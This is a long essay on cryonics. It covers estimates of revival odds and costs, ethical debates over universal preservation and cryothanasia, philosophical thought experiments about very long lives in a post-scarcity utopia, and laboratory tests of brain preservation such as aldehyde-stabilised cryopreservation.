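Other people's estimates differ so much that they hardly settle the matter. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012) reports odds of success from 1 in 4 to 1 in 435 among people who had gone through the possible failures one by one. If 1 in 4 means odds of 4 to 1 against, the highest estimate is a 20 per cent chance, which is 25 times Hanson's break-even point. The lowest, read the same way, is less than a third of the break-even point. Nobody has ever revived a cryonics patient, so there is no record of success to check these estimates against.

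Story objects that the buyer risks more than her money. She might wake in what he calls a trap, a life no longer worth living that she cannot end. Unscrupulous researchers might experiment on her. Or a company might run her emulation at 10,000 times normal speed in a tedious virtual world and not let her leave, so that fifty years outside would feel to her like 500,000.

Hanson considers torture a minor worry. He asked his social media followers how likely they would be to torture a revived ancient person, and noted that real torture is far rarer than their answers implied, because societies restrain people who might want to do it. That offers some reassurance about cruelty, but not all of Story's traps require cruelty. For example, a well-meant ban on suicide could keep someone in a life she found unbearable.

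Even a small chance of a trap can change whether the wager is worth its price. At 3 per cent and $7 million, revival is worth $210,000 to the woman in the example, well above the price. Suppose she also sees one chance in 500 of a trap so bad that she would count it as a loss of $100 million. That lowers the wager's value by $200,000, to $10,000, which is less than the price. The wager would still be worth its price if the chance of a trap were one in 1,000, but hardly anyone could claim to tell these two probabilities apart.

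Story's other objection is that she cannot judge life in the distant future by her current preferences, because living it would probably change her preferences and goals, as having a first child does. This casts doubt on the $7 million figure but does not show that it is too high. Refugees and young people leaving home also choose lives that will change them, and many of them are right to go.

### From one person to everyone

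*Cryonics for all?* (Thau, 2020) asks why governments should not fund, encourage or even require cryonics for everyone if it is a good wager for people who can afford it. Thau, an Oxford philosopher, starts from beneficence, the principle that one should benefit others where one can. In outline, an argument of this kind holds that governments should give people large benefits when the cost is reasonable, that a chance at a much longer life is such a benefit, and that governments should therefore promote cryonics. A public health service already works this way when it pays for an operation that will probably fail but is the patient's only hope.

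The strength of the conclusion depends on how likely preservation is to succeed. If the chance were 20 per cent, refusing to fund it would be like refusing to fund a cancer drug, but at 0.2 per cent it would be more like declining to buy everyone a lottery ticket.

The three policies also need different amounts of justification. Funding makes preservation available to people who could not otherwise afford it, and encouragement, such as a tax credit, makes choosing it more attractive. A requirement overrides people who have said no. In *Cryonics for all?* Thau answers the objection that some of these policies would violate autonomy by arguing that autonomy counts in their favour. One reason to agree is that death ends all of a person's choices, while someone who woke and disliked the future might still choose to die. That supports paying for people who want preservation. It is a much weaker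 argument for compulsion, because people who refuse have already made their choice, and in Story's traps they could not reverse what others had done to them.

Thau argues that neither cost nor population is a decisive objection. Preserved people take up little space, but reviving them would add to the population. At the present rate of about 60 million deaths a year, a century of universal preservation would put six billion people into storage, compared with about eight billion alive today. Cerullo responds to the population concern that society could delay revival until it had room, and that emulations could run in underground computers powered by desert sunlight. Delay would prevent crowding, but Cerullo acknowledges that the people in storage would have gained nothing if the right conditions never came.

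### The annual bill

Current cryonics prices come from a tiny industry, which by Hanson's count had frozen about 500 people in 54 years. *How to Cryopreserve Everyone* (Merkle 2014) estimates what it might cost if the industry grew to serve everyone. Merkle proposed spherical tanks with a radius of 30 metres, about the size of those that store liquefied natural gas. Each would hold 5.5 million heads and cost $150 million to $200 million, or less than $40 a head. A large tank loses less heat per person because its volume grows faster than its surface, and he calculated that the nitrogen to keep one head cold would cost no more than about 35 cents a year. Most of the expense would be the procedure at the time of death, which he thought could cost $1,350 if trained staff performed it millions of times.

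He put the total below $1,500 for a head and $3,500 for a whole body. *The cost of universal cryonics* puts the cost at about $6,000 a person before storage. Nectome, a new American company that uses chemical preservation, charges more. Harms's essay *Nectome* gives an early price of as little as $20,000, available until the end of April 2026. Harms discloses in the essay that he bought two of the company's preservations and wants it to succeed.

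The table multiplies each price by about 60 million deaths and compares the result with world health spending of about $10 trillion a year.

| Price per person | Basis | Annual bill | Share of health spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | Merkle, head only, at mass scale | $90 billion | 1% |
| $6,000 | *The cost of universal cryonics*, without storage | $360 billion | 4% |
| $20,000 | Nectome's early price, 2026 | $1.2 trillion | 12% |
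| $28,000 | Hanson's cheaper provider, 2021 | $1.7 trillion | 17% |
| $80,000 | Hanson's dearer provider, 2021 | $4.8 trillion | 48% |

At the prices customers have faced, preserving everyone would cost between an eighth and a half of what the world spends on health. At Merkle's price, it would cost about as much as a modest new health programme. Merkle, an advocate, based that price on rough guesses and published it before anyone had tried the procedure on anything like that scale. Some cryonicists expect costs to rise to $500,000 or more a person, because preserved people are helpless and would need storage as secure as a nuclear power station. Preserving everyone would then cost at least $30 trillion a year, three times what the world spends on health.

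World averages also don't show how the burden would differ between countries. Merkle's $1,500 for each death works out at about $11 a year for every living person. This cost would be small for a rich country but a large addition to health budgets in the poorest countries. Many people there die far from any hospital, and a trained team would have to reach them quickly.

### Lives now and new lives later

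The same money could save people dying of preventable diseases. A common rough estimate is that donating about $5,000 to prevent malaria saves one child's life. If preservation costs $28,000 and works 5 per cent of the time, each revival costs $560,000, enough to save 112 children. At Merkle's price and the same success rate, each revival costs $30,000, enough to save six.

A supporter can reply that a revived person might live for thousands of years, but so might a rescued child, if she lives to see a cure for ageing or has herself preserved at the end of her life. The objection is therefore serious for a public programme, because the money could buy bed nets and vaccines instead. It is less serious for private buyers, since few people would criticise them for spending $28,000 on a car.

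Another objection comes from the total view. A future society able to revive people could presumably also create as many new people as its resources allowed. If each revived person took the place of a new person who would have been just as happy, total well-being would be the same, and preserving the dead would have achieved nothing. A person-affecting view avoids this result because it counts only the gain to the person who is revived.

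Hanson observes that most people would rather extend existing lives than create new ones. If a hospital let a man die and offered to help his wife have a baby instead, she would think it had failed them both. The total view can partly explain this preference, since his death would cause grief and leave his children without a father. But after a century or two in storage, he may have nobody left to grieve for him or need him, unless his family were preserved too. The more weight someone gives to the total view, the weaker the case for preserving everyone becomes, even though the same view supports filling space with people.

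### Absent or hostile revivers

Future people may not be interested in reviving the preserved. Minerva (2021), in *Cryonics*, suggests that they might have no meaningful connection with the preserved, or might differ from them profoundly, and so leave them in storage even when they could revive them. If everyone were preserved, the industry would be larger and less likely to go bankrupt. Hanson guesses that growing from a thousand customers to a million would improve both cost and reliability tenfold. But he also says that future people's willingness to revive the preserved is no great worry when only a few thousand are waiting, and would become a real question with billions.

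His solution is for customers to leave money for their revival, which is cheap if the delay is long. At a real return of 2 per cent a year, $1,000 grows to about $52,000 in two centuries. This could work for a few thousand people. If billions did it, the fund would be enormous and its owners could not vote, so the living might be tempted to tax it away. Each generation might instead revive its parents, but that depends on every generation caring enough to do so.

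Thau thinks the most serious challenge to her argument is the danger that revivers might inflict suffering. The problem is worse for a public programme, because a government that preserved everyone would take this risk on behalf of people who had never thought about it, whereas a private buyer at least accepts it for herself. Nectome says it will cremate clients if events the clients have specified make revival too dangerous, but this helps only while somebody is left to carry out the instruction.

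Pearce raises a different doubt in Immortalists Magazine's *The Case For Cryothanasia* (2022). He suspects that posthumans may see their ancestors as "sentient malware" and decide that reviving them would be unwise. He still intends to be preserved, because that leaves the decision open.

### Preservation before death

Providers normally have to wait until a doctor has declared the patient dead. By then a brain tumour or dementia may have destroyed much of what they hope to keep, and the brain starts to decay once blood stops reaching it. Minerva and Sandberg use "cryothanasia" to mean ending a terminal patient's life in order to preserve her in better condition. In practice, Nectome's method depends on a medically assisted death.

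Two of their cases show why a patient might want preservation before death. Kim Suozzi learned in 2011, in her early twenties, that she had brain cancer. She later stopped eating and drinking so that she would die before the cancer did more damage, and she died eleven days later. Thomas Donaldson, who also had a brain tumour, sued in California in 1990 for the right to be preserved before death. He lost, but the tumour went into remission, and cryonicists did not preserve him until 2006. If he had won, he could have lost up to sixteen years of life because of a wrong prognosis.

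Minerva and Sandberg argue that most objections to euthanasia do not apply to cryothanasia, because the doctor intends to pause a life so that it can continue, rather than end it to stop suffering. They compare this with operations in which surgeons cool a patient and stop her circulation. The intentions are similar, but surgeons know from experience that they can restart the heart, whereas nobody knows how to restart a preserved brain. Opponents of euthanasia can reasonably say that cryothanasia is still killing if the chance of revival is only 3 per cent.

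With cryothanasia, the patient stakes part of her life as well as her money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that preservation today would raise her chance of revival from 3 to 6 per cent but take away two good years. On average, she gains only if revival would give her more than about 67 years of equally good life. A patient with two bad weeks left gives up almost nothing. Someone in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease has the hardest choice, because she may have several good years left but could lose memories she wants to keep during each of those years.

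Pearce would go further and let healthy old people choose cryothanasia, because he considers ageing itself a terminal disease. This could be dangerous if the state also paid for preservation. Years of nursing care cost far more than Merkle's $1,500, so a government or a tired family might come to see freezing as a cheaper form of care.

### People who would refuse

Some people would not want preservation even if it were free and reliable. They may believe in an afterlife, want their families to have a grave to visit, or feel that one life is enough. An aim that concerns only involuntary death gives no reason to preserve them. Pearce proposes making cryonics opt-out, so that doctors would preserve everyone who had not refused, and cryothanasia opt-in. Opt-out cryonics would reach the many people who die without having decided, but it would also preserve some who would have refused if asked.

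Cerullo expects people to keep the right to refuse preservation, as they can refuse other medical treatment, although he accepts that families may press their relatives to sign up once the procedure works. Children and people with advanced dementia would still need someone to decide for them. Even a programme that reached everybody would therefore leave some people dead because they had refused, and would preserve some who had not made the decision themselves.

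### Preservation and the speed of AI

In 2026 Nectome paid for an essay whose author argues that some people want superintelligent machines quickly because they see them as the only way to save themselves or others from death. These people would have less reason to hurry if preservation could keep the dying until safer technology arrived. In support, the author reports from personal experience that plans for preservation brought a kind of inner peace.

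The logic is sound, but the effect depends on how well preservation works. If a year's delay in curing all disease and ageing means 60 million more deaths, preserving everyone with a 5 per cent chance of revival would reduce the expected loss only to 57 million lives. With a 50 per cent chance it would fall to 30 million, and waiting would be much easier to justify. At present hardly anyone is preserved, so the reduction is close to zero. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons to hurry, which would remain even if everyone who died were preserved.

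## Thought experiments about life without need or death

Someone who pays for preservation is betting that several more centuries of life would be worth having. Nobody has lived that long, so philosophers and novelists have had to imagine it, usually in a world where poverty, disease and work have also ended.

### What an imagined life can show

A thought experiment about value changes one feature of a familiar case to see whether the value disappears. Most people admire a woman who climbs Everest, and would admire a passenger flown to the top by helicopter much less. Both women get the view, so people must be admiring something about the climb. This shows what people value, but not that they are right to value it, or that cheap flights to the summit will ever exist.

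In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom applies the method to a whole civilisation. He calls his imagined world a "philosophical particle accelerator" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Deep Utopia*) because extreme conditions can separate values that normally occur together. For example, a job provides money, company, skill and a sense of being useful, and few people could say which they would miss most. Imagining a world where nobody needs the money lets us consider the other three on their own.

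Extreme cases can also mislead. In *Visualizing Utopia*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky observes that descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, totalitarian because they dwell on particular ways of living, and alien because so much has changed. These may be faults of the description and not of the life, just as a novel about a contented family would probably bore its readers even if the family enjoyed living that way.

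In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom said that the present world without childhood leukaemia seems better, but that if we keep adding improvements, the result eventually stops being attractive, which he compared to plastic surgery. He thinks this is because people's goals belong to their present circumstances, so life in a world where none of those goals applies looks like somebody else's. If he is right, a reader's lack of enthusiasm for a distant utopia is weak evidence against it. Her judgment about leukaemia is much more reliable, because she has to imagine only one change.

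### The steps to a solved world

*Deep Utopia* takes the form of lectures that an older Bostrom gives to fictional students over a week. He assumes that people have developed superintelligent machines safely and used them well, and asks what would be left for humans to do.

How much people would still need to do depends on how far the technology goes. Suppose a baker jogs, learns Italian in the evenings, and has a friend who rings him when she is unhappy. In a post-scarcity society, he could feed his children without working, but his customers would still want bread. In a post-work society, machines would bake better bread for less. He would lose his job and the pride of being useful to the neighbourhood, though he would still have to jog to stay fit.

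Bostrom calls the next step the post-instrumental condition, in which no practical result depends on human effort. Tiny robots would exercise the baker's body while he slept, and a machine could edit his brain so that he knew Italian. His friend might find an artificial companion better to talk to. Smith, who blogs for The Times of Israel, illustrates the step with Bill Gates, who does not have to work but still has to brush his teeth.

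The last step is what Bostrom calls a plastic world, where people can alter anything, including their own bodies and minds. The baker's character would no longer be hard to change. He could become patient overnight, which normally takes years of practice, and he could stop minding that nobody needed him.

Growing richer has not brought people close to giving up work so far. Bostrom recalled on the podcast that the economist John Maynard Keynes, writing almost a century ago, expected his successors to be four to eight times richer and to have hardly any need to work. Working hours have fallen by perhaps a quarter, and people have used most of the gains to consume more, partly to outdo one another. Two billionaires might keep competing to own the world's largest yacht, but that would not give the baker a job if machines built better yachts than people could.

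### What Bostrom offers in place of need

Hammerton (2024), in an academic review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* that shares its title, reports that Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a fairly superficial problem. Bostrom proposes a culture that teaches people to use leisure well, through art, sport, nature, games and conversation. The deeper problem is that in a post-instrumental world even a hobby is an inefficient way to get its results.

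Pleasure does not depend on being needed, and Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that it might be the most important thing in utopia. He added that people who look down on pleasure might change their minds if they could sample what utopia would offer. He would also attach the pleasure to what he calls experience texture, such as appreciating beauty or understanding some truth. Novelty might run out, but he thinks some pleasures renew themselves. In a passage that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in his *Book Review*, the 162,330th cup of tea, on someone's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one she drank a century earlier.

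For people who want something to do, he proposes artificial purpose. A golfer, for example, adopts the goal of getting a ball into eighteen holes using only a club. The restriction must be part of the goal, or the golfer could carry the ball to each hole by hand or have a machine do it. People already put a great deal of effort into goals of this kind, so the proposal requires no change in human nature.

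A golfer may still feel that nothing depends on where the ball goes. Bostrom replies that other people can give her a more natural purpose. If she cares about a friend, and the friend wants her personally to do something, no machine can do it in her place. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky, and imagines someone who pledges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest. His objection is fair when a person adopts a wish just to keep somebody busy. It applies less to a wedding speech, an example given by the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg. The couple want their friend's own words, and would be disappointed by a better speech from a machine.

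Similarly, a family has not kept up a custom if robots perform it. Bostrom also expects people to notice what he calls quiet values, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares these values to stars, which are still there during the day but hidden by the sun's light.

Whether all this makes a life meaningful depends on the theory of meaning. Hammerton explains that on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce value in the world, which people cannot do if their efforts are redundant. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to love and appreciate the good. Hammerton thinks Bostrom has found at least one plausible theory on which life in utopia could be very meaningful, but does not defend it against its rivals. Bostrom also does not explain how to weigh great pleasure against a shortage of meaning, which readers would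 need to know to judge whether the exchange was worthwhile.

### Objections from the reviews

Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, a computer could predict exactly how much anyone would be able to lift after a year's work, and only chance interruptions, such as missing a session for a funeral, would decide the contest. If athletes had artificial bodies, the richest would buy the best one. This is a serious problem for spectators and champions, but it matters less to amateurs, many of whom already enter races they are certain to lose. People also still play chess decades after computers became better at it.

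He is more enthusiastic about Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones without the technology, where a climber who fell would really die. He asks what should happen if she lay in a crevasse and begged for rescue. She accepted the danger when she set out, but by the time she calls for help, her suffering is no longer voluntary in any ordinary sense, and a rule against rescuing her would force it on her. Yet if a password could summon help, she would not be facing the risk she came for.

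Alexander also imagines using an experience machine, a device that simulates a complete life, to live as Napoleon for a century with little or no memory of any other life. This would make effort and failure seem real again. But a person who had forgotten choosing the simulation could not regard its miseries as chosen, and someone who suffered through the retreat from Moscow might wish he had never been born.

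Another objection is that the solved world would never arrive. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, argues that as soon as one lineage of people or machines reproduces faster than it dies, it will grow exponentially and compete with everyone else for resources. Even a civilisation expanding at almost the speed of light has only finite resources at any time. Someone who wanted to turn a mountain into candy would find that ten thousand other superintelligences also wanted to use it. He does not expect the competition to be hostile, because evolution often rewards cooperation. He adds that everyone in such a world would have something to strive for.

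His argument leaves people with a purpose but makes the other hopes harder to fulfil, because some people would lose a competition for land or energy that they never agreed to enter. A world government might prevent this competition by limiting reproduction, but the limit would have to hold everywhere and for as long as the utopia lasted.

A review in Arena criticizes Bostrom for considering only how humans would fare. It argues that a solved world would mostly contain other kinds of mind, and that any humans who lived to see it would want to change too. Bostrom warns, in a line quoted by The Independent, that with perfect technology we would either be "bored out of our minds" or turn ourselves into "pleasure blobs". The philosopher Bernard Williams had made a similar argument half a century earlier, that anyone who lived long enough would either be bored or have to become something else.

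### The Makropulos argument

Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek, which Leoš Janáček made into an opera. Elina Makropulos drank an elixir of life prepared by her father, a court physician, and has been forty-two for three hundred years. Everything bores her and leaves her indifferent. She refuses another dose and dies.

Bernard Williams's 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case* relies on what he calls categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living. Wanting to finish writing a book can be one, but wanting dinner usually is not, because it assumes that one will be alive at dinner time. According to Williams, an endless life is worth wanting only if the same person would be living it and it would be suitably related to the aims for which that person now wants to survive.

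He then presents a dilemma. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could happen to her and mean something to a woman with that character will eventually have happened, and she will run out of categorical desires. If her character keeps changing, she may avoid boredom, but the resulting life will no longer serve the aims for which she wanted to survive.

John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, has done the most to answer the first half. Burley (2009) reports his objection that Williams sets too high a standard by requiring that boredom be unthinkable in an endless life, when nobody requires this of an ordinary one. Fischer has also argued that some pleasures, such as good food and music, can be repeated indefinitely if they are spaced out. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) distinguishes desires about one's own experiences from desires about other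 people. For example, a woman who had tired of ice cream might still want her great-grandchildren to enjoy it.

These replies work well against the claim that boredom is inevitable, but less well against the fear that it is likely, because a person can lose her appetite for music, food and company at once, as happens in severe depression. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) argues instead that the director of a highly effective malaria programme would still have very good reasons to stay alive even if she found her life utterly tedious. That answer would not help her in a post-instrumental world, where machines would run the programme.

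The same article answers the second half by noting that toddlers have good reason to grow up, although as adults they will want things that mean nothing to them now. Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* makes a similar appeal. Its imaginary writer introduces himself as one of the reader's possible futures and says he is to the reader as the full moon is to the crescent. The comparison with toddlers shows that a person can have reason to survive into a life whose aims she does not yet share. It is less clear that she has much reason to care about a being ten thousand years from now that remembers nothing about her.

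The aim of ending involuntary death requires only that a person can go on living whenever she still wants to, so she may not need to want now to be alive in the year 12,000. If her desires change gradually, she may have reason at every stage to want the next decade, without ever having wanted the whole series of decades.

The philosopher A. G. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion: some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This is persuasive if the choice is irrevocable. Philosophers distinguish true immortality, in which a person cannot die, from medical immortality, in which she does not age or fall ill but can still end her life. Gorman's warning is much weaker against medical immortality, because someone who no longer enjoys living can choose to die. Elina made that choice, and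 nothing in her story shows that her first century was a mistake.

### Fun theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, asked in a series of blog posts in 2008 and 2009 what would make a very long life worth living, and whether those things would run out. He called the subject fun theory.

His first condition is challenge. He argues that life, like a video game, should not always become easier. A good future would replace tedious work with better work, so that people would enjoy doing it as well as achieving its goals.

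Challenges also have to be new. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a man called Peer reprograms himself to be passionately interested in one pastime after another, and carves more than 160,000 table legs. He is never bored, but Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor life because Peer learns almost nothing. Learning can also make an activity less fun. A child enjoys noughts and crosses until she sees that careful players always draw, and after that every game is the same. Yudkowsky proposes that people become more intelligent as they age, so that they can understand games that were previously beyond them.

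The third condition is rising skill. People get used to whatever they have, so he thinks a good life needs continual improvement more than a high level of comfort. But each improvement may take more resources than the last. In an invented example, a person starts with the energy of one star and needs twice as much every century to keep her life getting better. After 37 centuries, she would need about 137 billion stars, roughly a galaxy. Someone who needed only a fixed addition each century could go on far longer, so how long a life can stay good depends on how fast its needs grow, which nobody knows.

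In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky argues that a better future would shock people from the present. He imagines dropping Benjamin Franklin into the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky is sure the change would also amaze, disgust and frighten him. Writers who want to sell a utopia make it reassuring, which makes it dull.

Yudkowsky tested the idea that good futures would shock us by inventing a world that contained every change that offended him but was arguably good. People there kept scientific knowledge secret so that everyone could have the pleasure of discovering it. He found the world so attractive that he began to wonder whether abolishing textbooks might be a good idea. He warns against treating shock as a sign of improvement, because most possible changes are for the worse. But if good futures would shock us too, disgust at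 Bostrom's utopia is a weak argument against it. Yudkowsky's conversion also suggests that a vivid enough description can make almost anything appealing.

### The Culture

Alexander complains mainly that none of the stories in *Deep Utopia* is set in utopia, so readers cannot judge whether people there live well. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks had already written a series of stories set in one, beginning with *Consider Phlebas* (1987). His utopia, the Culture, is a civilisation of trillions of people and machines, without money or disease, run very kindly by artificial intelligences called Minds. Its humans can produce drugs from glands in their bodies and change sex at will. Most die after three or four centuries, although they could live longer, because their society believes death gives life a shape.

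Banks raises the problem of redundancy in *Look to Windward* (2000). A composer asks a Mind whether it could write a symphony as good as his. It says it could, and he asks what the point is of writing one himself. The Mind replies that some people struggle for days to climb a mountain, only to find a party picnicking at the top after arriving by aircraft. The climbers could have flown too, if all they wanted was the view. In the same novel, people raft down rivers of lava, and some of them refuse to keep a stored copy of their minds that would let them come back if they died.

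Such people seem to have managed on artificial purpose. Critics reply that they are pets, with no influence on anything important. Yudkowsky objected in his series that the Minds reduce the human characters to hangers-on, and suggested keeping superintelligences out of the activities that give human lives their point. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a bored champion travels to a cruel empire that chooses its ruler by a game. His success helps bring down the empire, which is the most important thing he ever does, but he learns afterwards that the Minds had planned it.

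Alexander points out that most people alive today have no influence on history either. Hardly anyone concludes that their lives are worthless. But a parent or a nurse today is necessary to somebody, and the Culture's citizens have mostly lost this. They still have friends who want their company in particular, and Bostrom expects this kind of purpose to last.

Banks writes in *Consider Phlebas* that the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from its own resources is the urge not to feel useless. The Culture's answer is Contact, an organisation that intervenes in less fortunate civilisations. Contact can employ only a tiny minority of citizens, and it would have nobody left to help if it succeeded everywhere. Nearly all the novels follow Contact's agents or outsiders, which suggests that Banks found it hard to write about an ordinary day in utopia.

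### Which hardships a good life needs

The Culture's difficulty applies to any plan to end involuntary suffering. A nurse on a children's cancer ward is useful in a way that a golfer is not, and a cure would take that usefulness from her. That loss is real, but it cannot justify keeping the disease, because the children would then be suffering so that she could be useful.

The objections about challenge, novelty and skill are strong against a plan to remove all hardship. If every wish came true immediately, nobody could climb, compose or win anything, and the pleasure that replaced these activities would not satisfy everyone. But climbers and composers choose their difficulties. They do not need migraines or malaria, and a world without either could still have mountains that are hard to climb. The objections do count against versions of Pearce's programme that would abolish every unpleasant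 feeling, if climbers want the pain as well as the climb.

Boredom is less straightforward, because someone who finds an endless life tedious has not chosen to be bored. If Williams is right about such a person, ending death and need would create a new form of involuntary suffering. To relieve it, they would need harder things to do, a way to change, or permission to die, none of which requires anyone to suffer against their will.

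Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that getting rid of the bad things in human and animal life might be reason enough on its own to want utopia. In a footnote in his book, quoted in *Book review* (2024) on the Bayesian Investor blog, he mocks the wish to keep nature as it is by imagining an advanced civilisation that arrives on Earth and decides that the most important thing is to preserve the ecosystem in its natural splendour, especially its predators. The civilisation's list of predators begins with human psychopaths.

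## Laboratory tests of brain preservation

A person who dies this year could have the very long life that Bostrom imagines only if her brain stays intact until somebody can repair or copy it. To check whether preservation keeps a brain intact, experimenters look at preserved tissue under a microscope to see whether its fine structure has survived. They follow nerve fibres from one synapse (a junction between neurons) to the next to see whether someone could trace the connectome. They also warm tissue up to see whether it works again. The person herself would care most about whether anyone could recover her memories, which nobody has yet done with a preserved mammal's brain.

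A good result on one test is little evidence of how the tissue would do on the others. The connections between neurons can be traceable in a chemically fixed brain, but those neurons will never fire again. Neurons in a slice of rewarmed brain tissue may fire normally even though no one knows whether the slice holds a memory.

### What happens after the heart stops

Enzymes begin to break down neurons within minutes after blood stops circulating, but the blood vessels cause a more urgent problem. Harms explains in *Nectome* that the cells lining the capillaries swell when they run out of oxygen, blood cells get stuck in the narrowed passages, and clots form. Doctors call this the no-reflow phenomenon. At normal temperatures it begins after a few minutes, and Harms writes that by fifteen minutes most of the brain is more or less permanently cut off from blood flow, even with blood thinners.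 *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* (2026), a review that has not yet passed peer review, adds that cells in the vessel walls contract and that the walls eventually break down.

The only quick way to get chemicals into a whole brain is to pump fluid through its blood vessels, which is called perfusion. After blood flow stops, capillaries close long before neurons fall apart, so a brain can still hold most of its structure when it is already too late to perfuse it well. Cold slows the damage. People have fallen into freezing water and survived at least an hour with no blood flow to the brain.

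### Ice, glass and fixative

Cold can stop decay almost completely, but water expands and forms crystals as it freezes. Gregory Fahy, a cryobiologist at the Californian company 21st Century Medicine, and his colleagues perfused rabbit brains with glycerol and froze them slowly. The ice left large cavities that severely distorted the tissue.

Cryoprotectants, such as the ethylene glycol used in many car antifreezes, are chemicals that replace some of the water in tissue and stop the rest from crystallising. If the concentration is high enough, the liquid thickens as it cools until it becomes a glass. This process, called vitrification, lets living cells reach very low temperatures without ice (Fahy and Wowk, 2015, *Principles of Cryopreservation by Vitrification*).

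The high concentration of cryoprotectants also shrinks the brain. Water crosses the blood-brain barrier faster than cryoprotectants do, so a strong solution in the vessels draws water out of the tissue. According to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a critical essay on recent vitrification work, the solution M22 has about 100 times the osmotic concentration of blood plasma, and the brain loses at least half its weight. The shrinkage presses the nerve fibres so tightly together that an observer cannot tell one from another. Cryonicists nevertheless take a shrunken brain as a good sign, because it shows that the solution reached the tissue.

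Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation (ASC) avoids most of this by fixing the brain with glutaraldehyde before adding any cryoprotectant. Glutaraldehyde forms bridges between proteins. It stops decay almost instantly and holds molecules such as ion channels and receptors in place, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's page *21st Century Medicine's Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*. Experimenters can then raise the cryoprotectant concentration over several hours, slowly enough to avoid crushing the tissue.

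The same bridges stop the proteins from working. Doctors could not revive a fixed brain by warming it and restoring its blood supply. They would have to undo the chemistry molecule by molecule, or scan the brain and build an emulation. Vitrification without fixative might still allow simple biological revival, but so far it has preserved the brain's visible structure much less well.

### The Brain Preservation Prize

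The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth started the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2010 because he doubted that cryonics companies were preserving connectomes. Their microscope images showed tissue so dehydrated that he could not tell whether the connectome was preserved. The foundation offered a $100,000 prize, funded by a donor it later named as Saar Wilf. To win, an entrant had to preserve a whole brain with a traceable connectome, in a form that would very probably last at least a hundred years.

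Aurelia Song, an MIT graduate student who had volunteered for the foundation, joined 21st Century Medicine to try. She and Fahy described ASC in the peer-reviewed journal *Cryobiology* in 2015, with Song publishing under the name Robert McIntyre. They perfused rabbit and pig brains with glutaraldehyde and then ethylene glycol, stored them at −135°C, rewarmed them and examined them with electron microscopes. They wrote that preservation was "uniformly excellent" in both species, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Cryogenically frozen rabbit brain returned 'near-perfectly' from preservation*. The brains never went without circulation. In animals, pumps can take over from a beating heart once the animal is deeply unconscious, as they do in bypass surgery, one of Song's colleagues explains in a note published with her *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026).

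For the prize, Hayworth spent three days in the company's laboratory while Song preserved, vitrified and rewarmed one rabbit and one pig. He put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he was not watching them, and later imaged them himself at Janelia Research Campus, where he works. His microscope used an ion beam to shave away a very thin layer of tissue, photographed the new surface, and repeated this to build a three-dimensional picture. It could show details as small as 8 or 16 nanometres across, compared with about 100 nanometres for a synapse.

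The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* reports that synapses in the pig's brain were as well preserved as in the fixed tissue that researchers normally use for mapping connections, and that the fibres appeared traceable. The worst flaw was some abnormal clumping of fats inside cells, which did not seem to interfere with tracing. Hayworth examined one spot, chosen more or less at random, in each of four thin sections, as well as several other regions. He and Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist at Princeton, awarded the small-mammal prize in 2016 for the rabbit and the large-mammal prize in 2018 for the pig. Gizmodo reported that the small-mammal prize was $26,735.

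Hayworth's checks went well beyond ordinary peer review, but he was not completely independent. The entrant had volunteered for his foundation, which had also helped to fund the 2015 work. The foundation published all the image data, which is a stronger reason to trust the verdict because anyone can try to trace the fibres.

The small amount of brain he sampled is a more serious limit. The pig volumes that the foundation released would fit into a cube about 45 micrometres wide, narrower than a typical human hair. If a fifth of the brain had been ruined, four random samples would all have missed the damage about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). If half had been ruined, they would have missed it 6 per cent of the time. Hayworth also watched Song cut up the brain and saw no sign of ice damage, which makes large ruined areas less likely. The result is very good evidence that ASC preserves most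 of a pig's brain, but weaker evidence that it preserves every part.

*21st Century Medicine Wins the Small Mammal Brain Preservation Prize* (2016), from the cryonics supporters at Fight Aging!, called the rabbit result solid support for the view that cryopreserving a brain preserves the mind. But that result came from ASC, which cryonics companies were not using. Hayworth said in 2015 that their methods had failed to meet the prize requirements in five years, even under ideal laboratory conditions, and that he wished they would stop selling their services until they could show success in an animal. *Structural brain preservation*, a peer-reviewed 2024 review, found that ASC was the only technique that both had been shown to preserve a mammal's connectome and had an accepted argument that the preservation would last a century.

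### Starting after death

No country allows a surgeon to do to a dying patient what Song did to the pig. In Oregon, a terminally ill person has to swallow the prescribed drugs herself, and nobody can begin preservation until she is legally dead. Nectome, which Song co-founded, therefore spent years adapting ASC so that it could start after the heart had stopped.

In experiments on rats, Song found a limit of about twelve minutes without blood flow, provided that the animal had already received a blood thinner. The team then had to learn to operate quickly. In 2021, Song and two assistants took twenty-two minutes to preserve a pig, but she has since completed the surgery in four and a half minutes.

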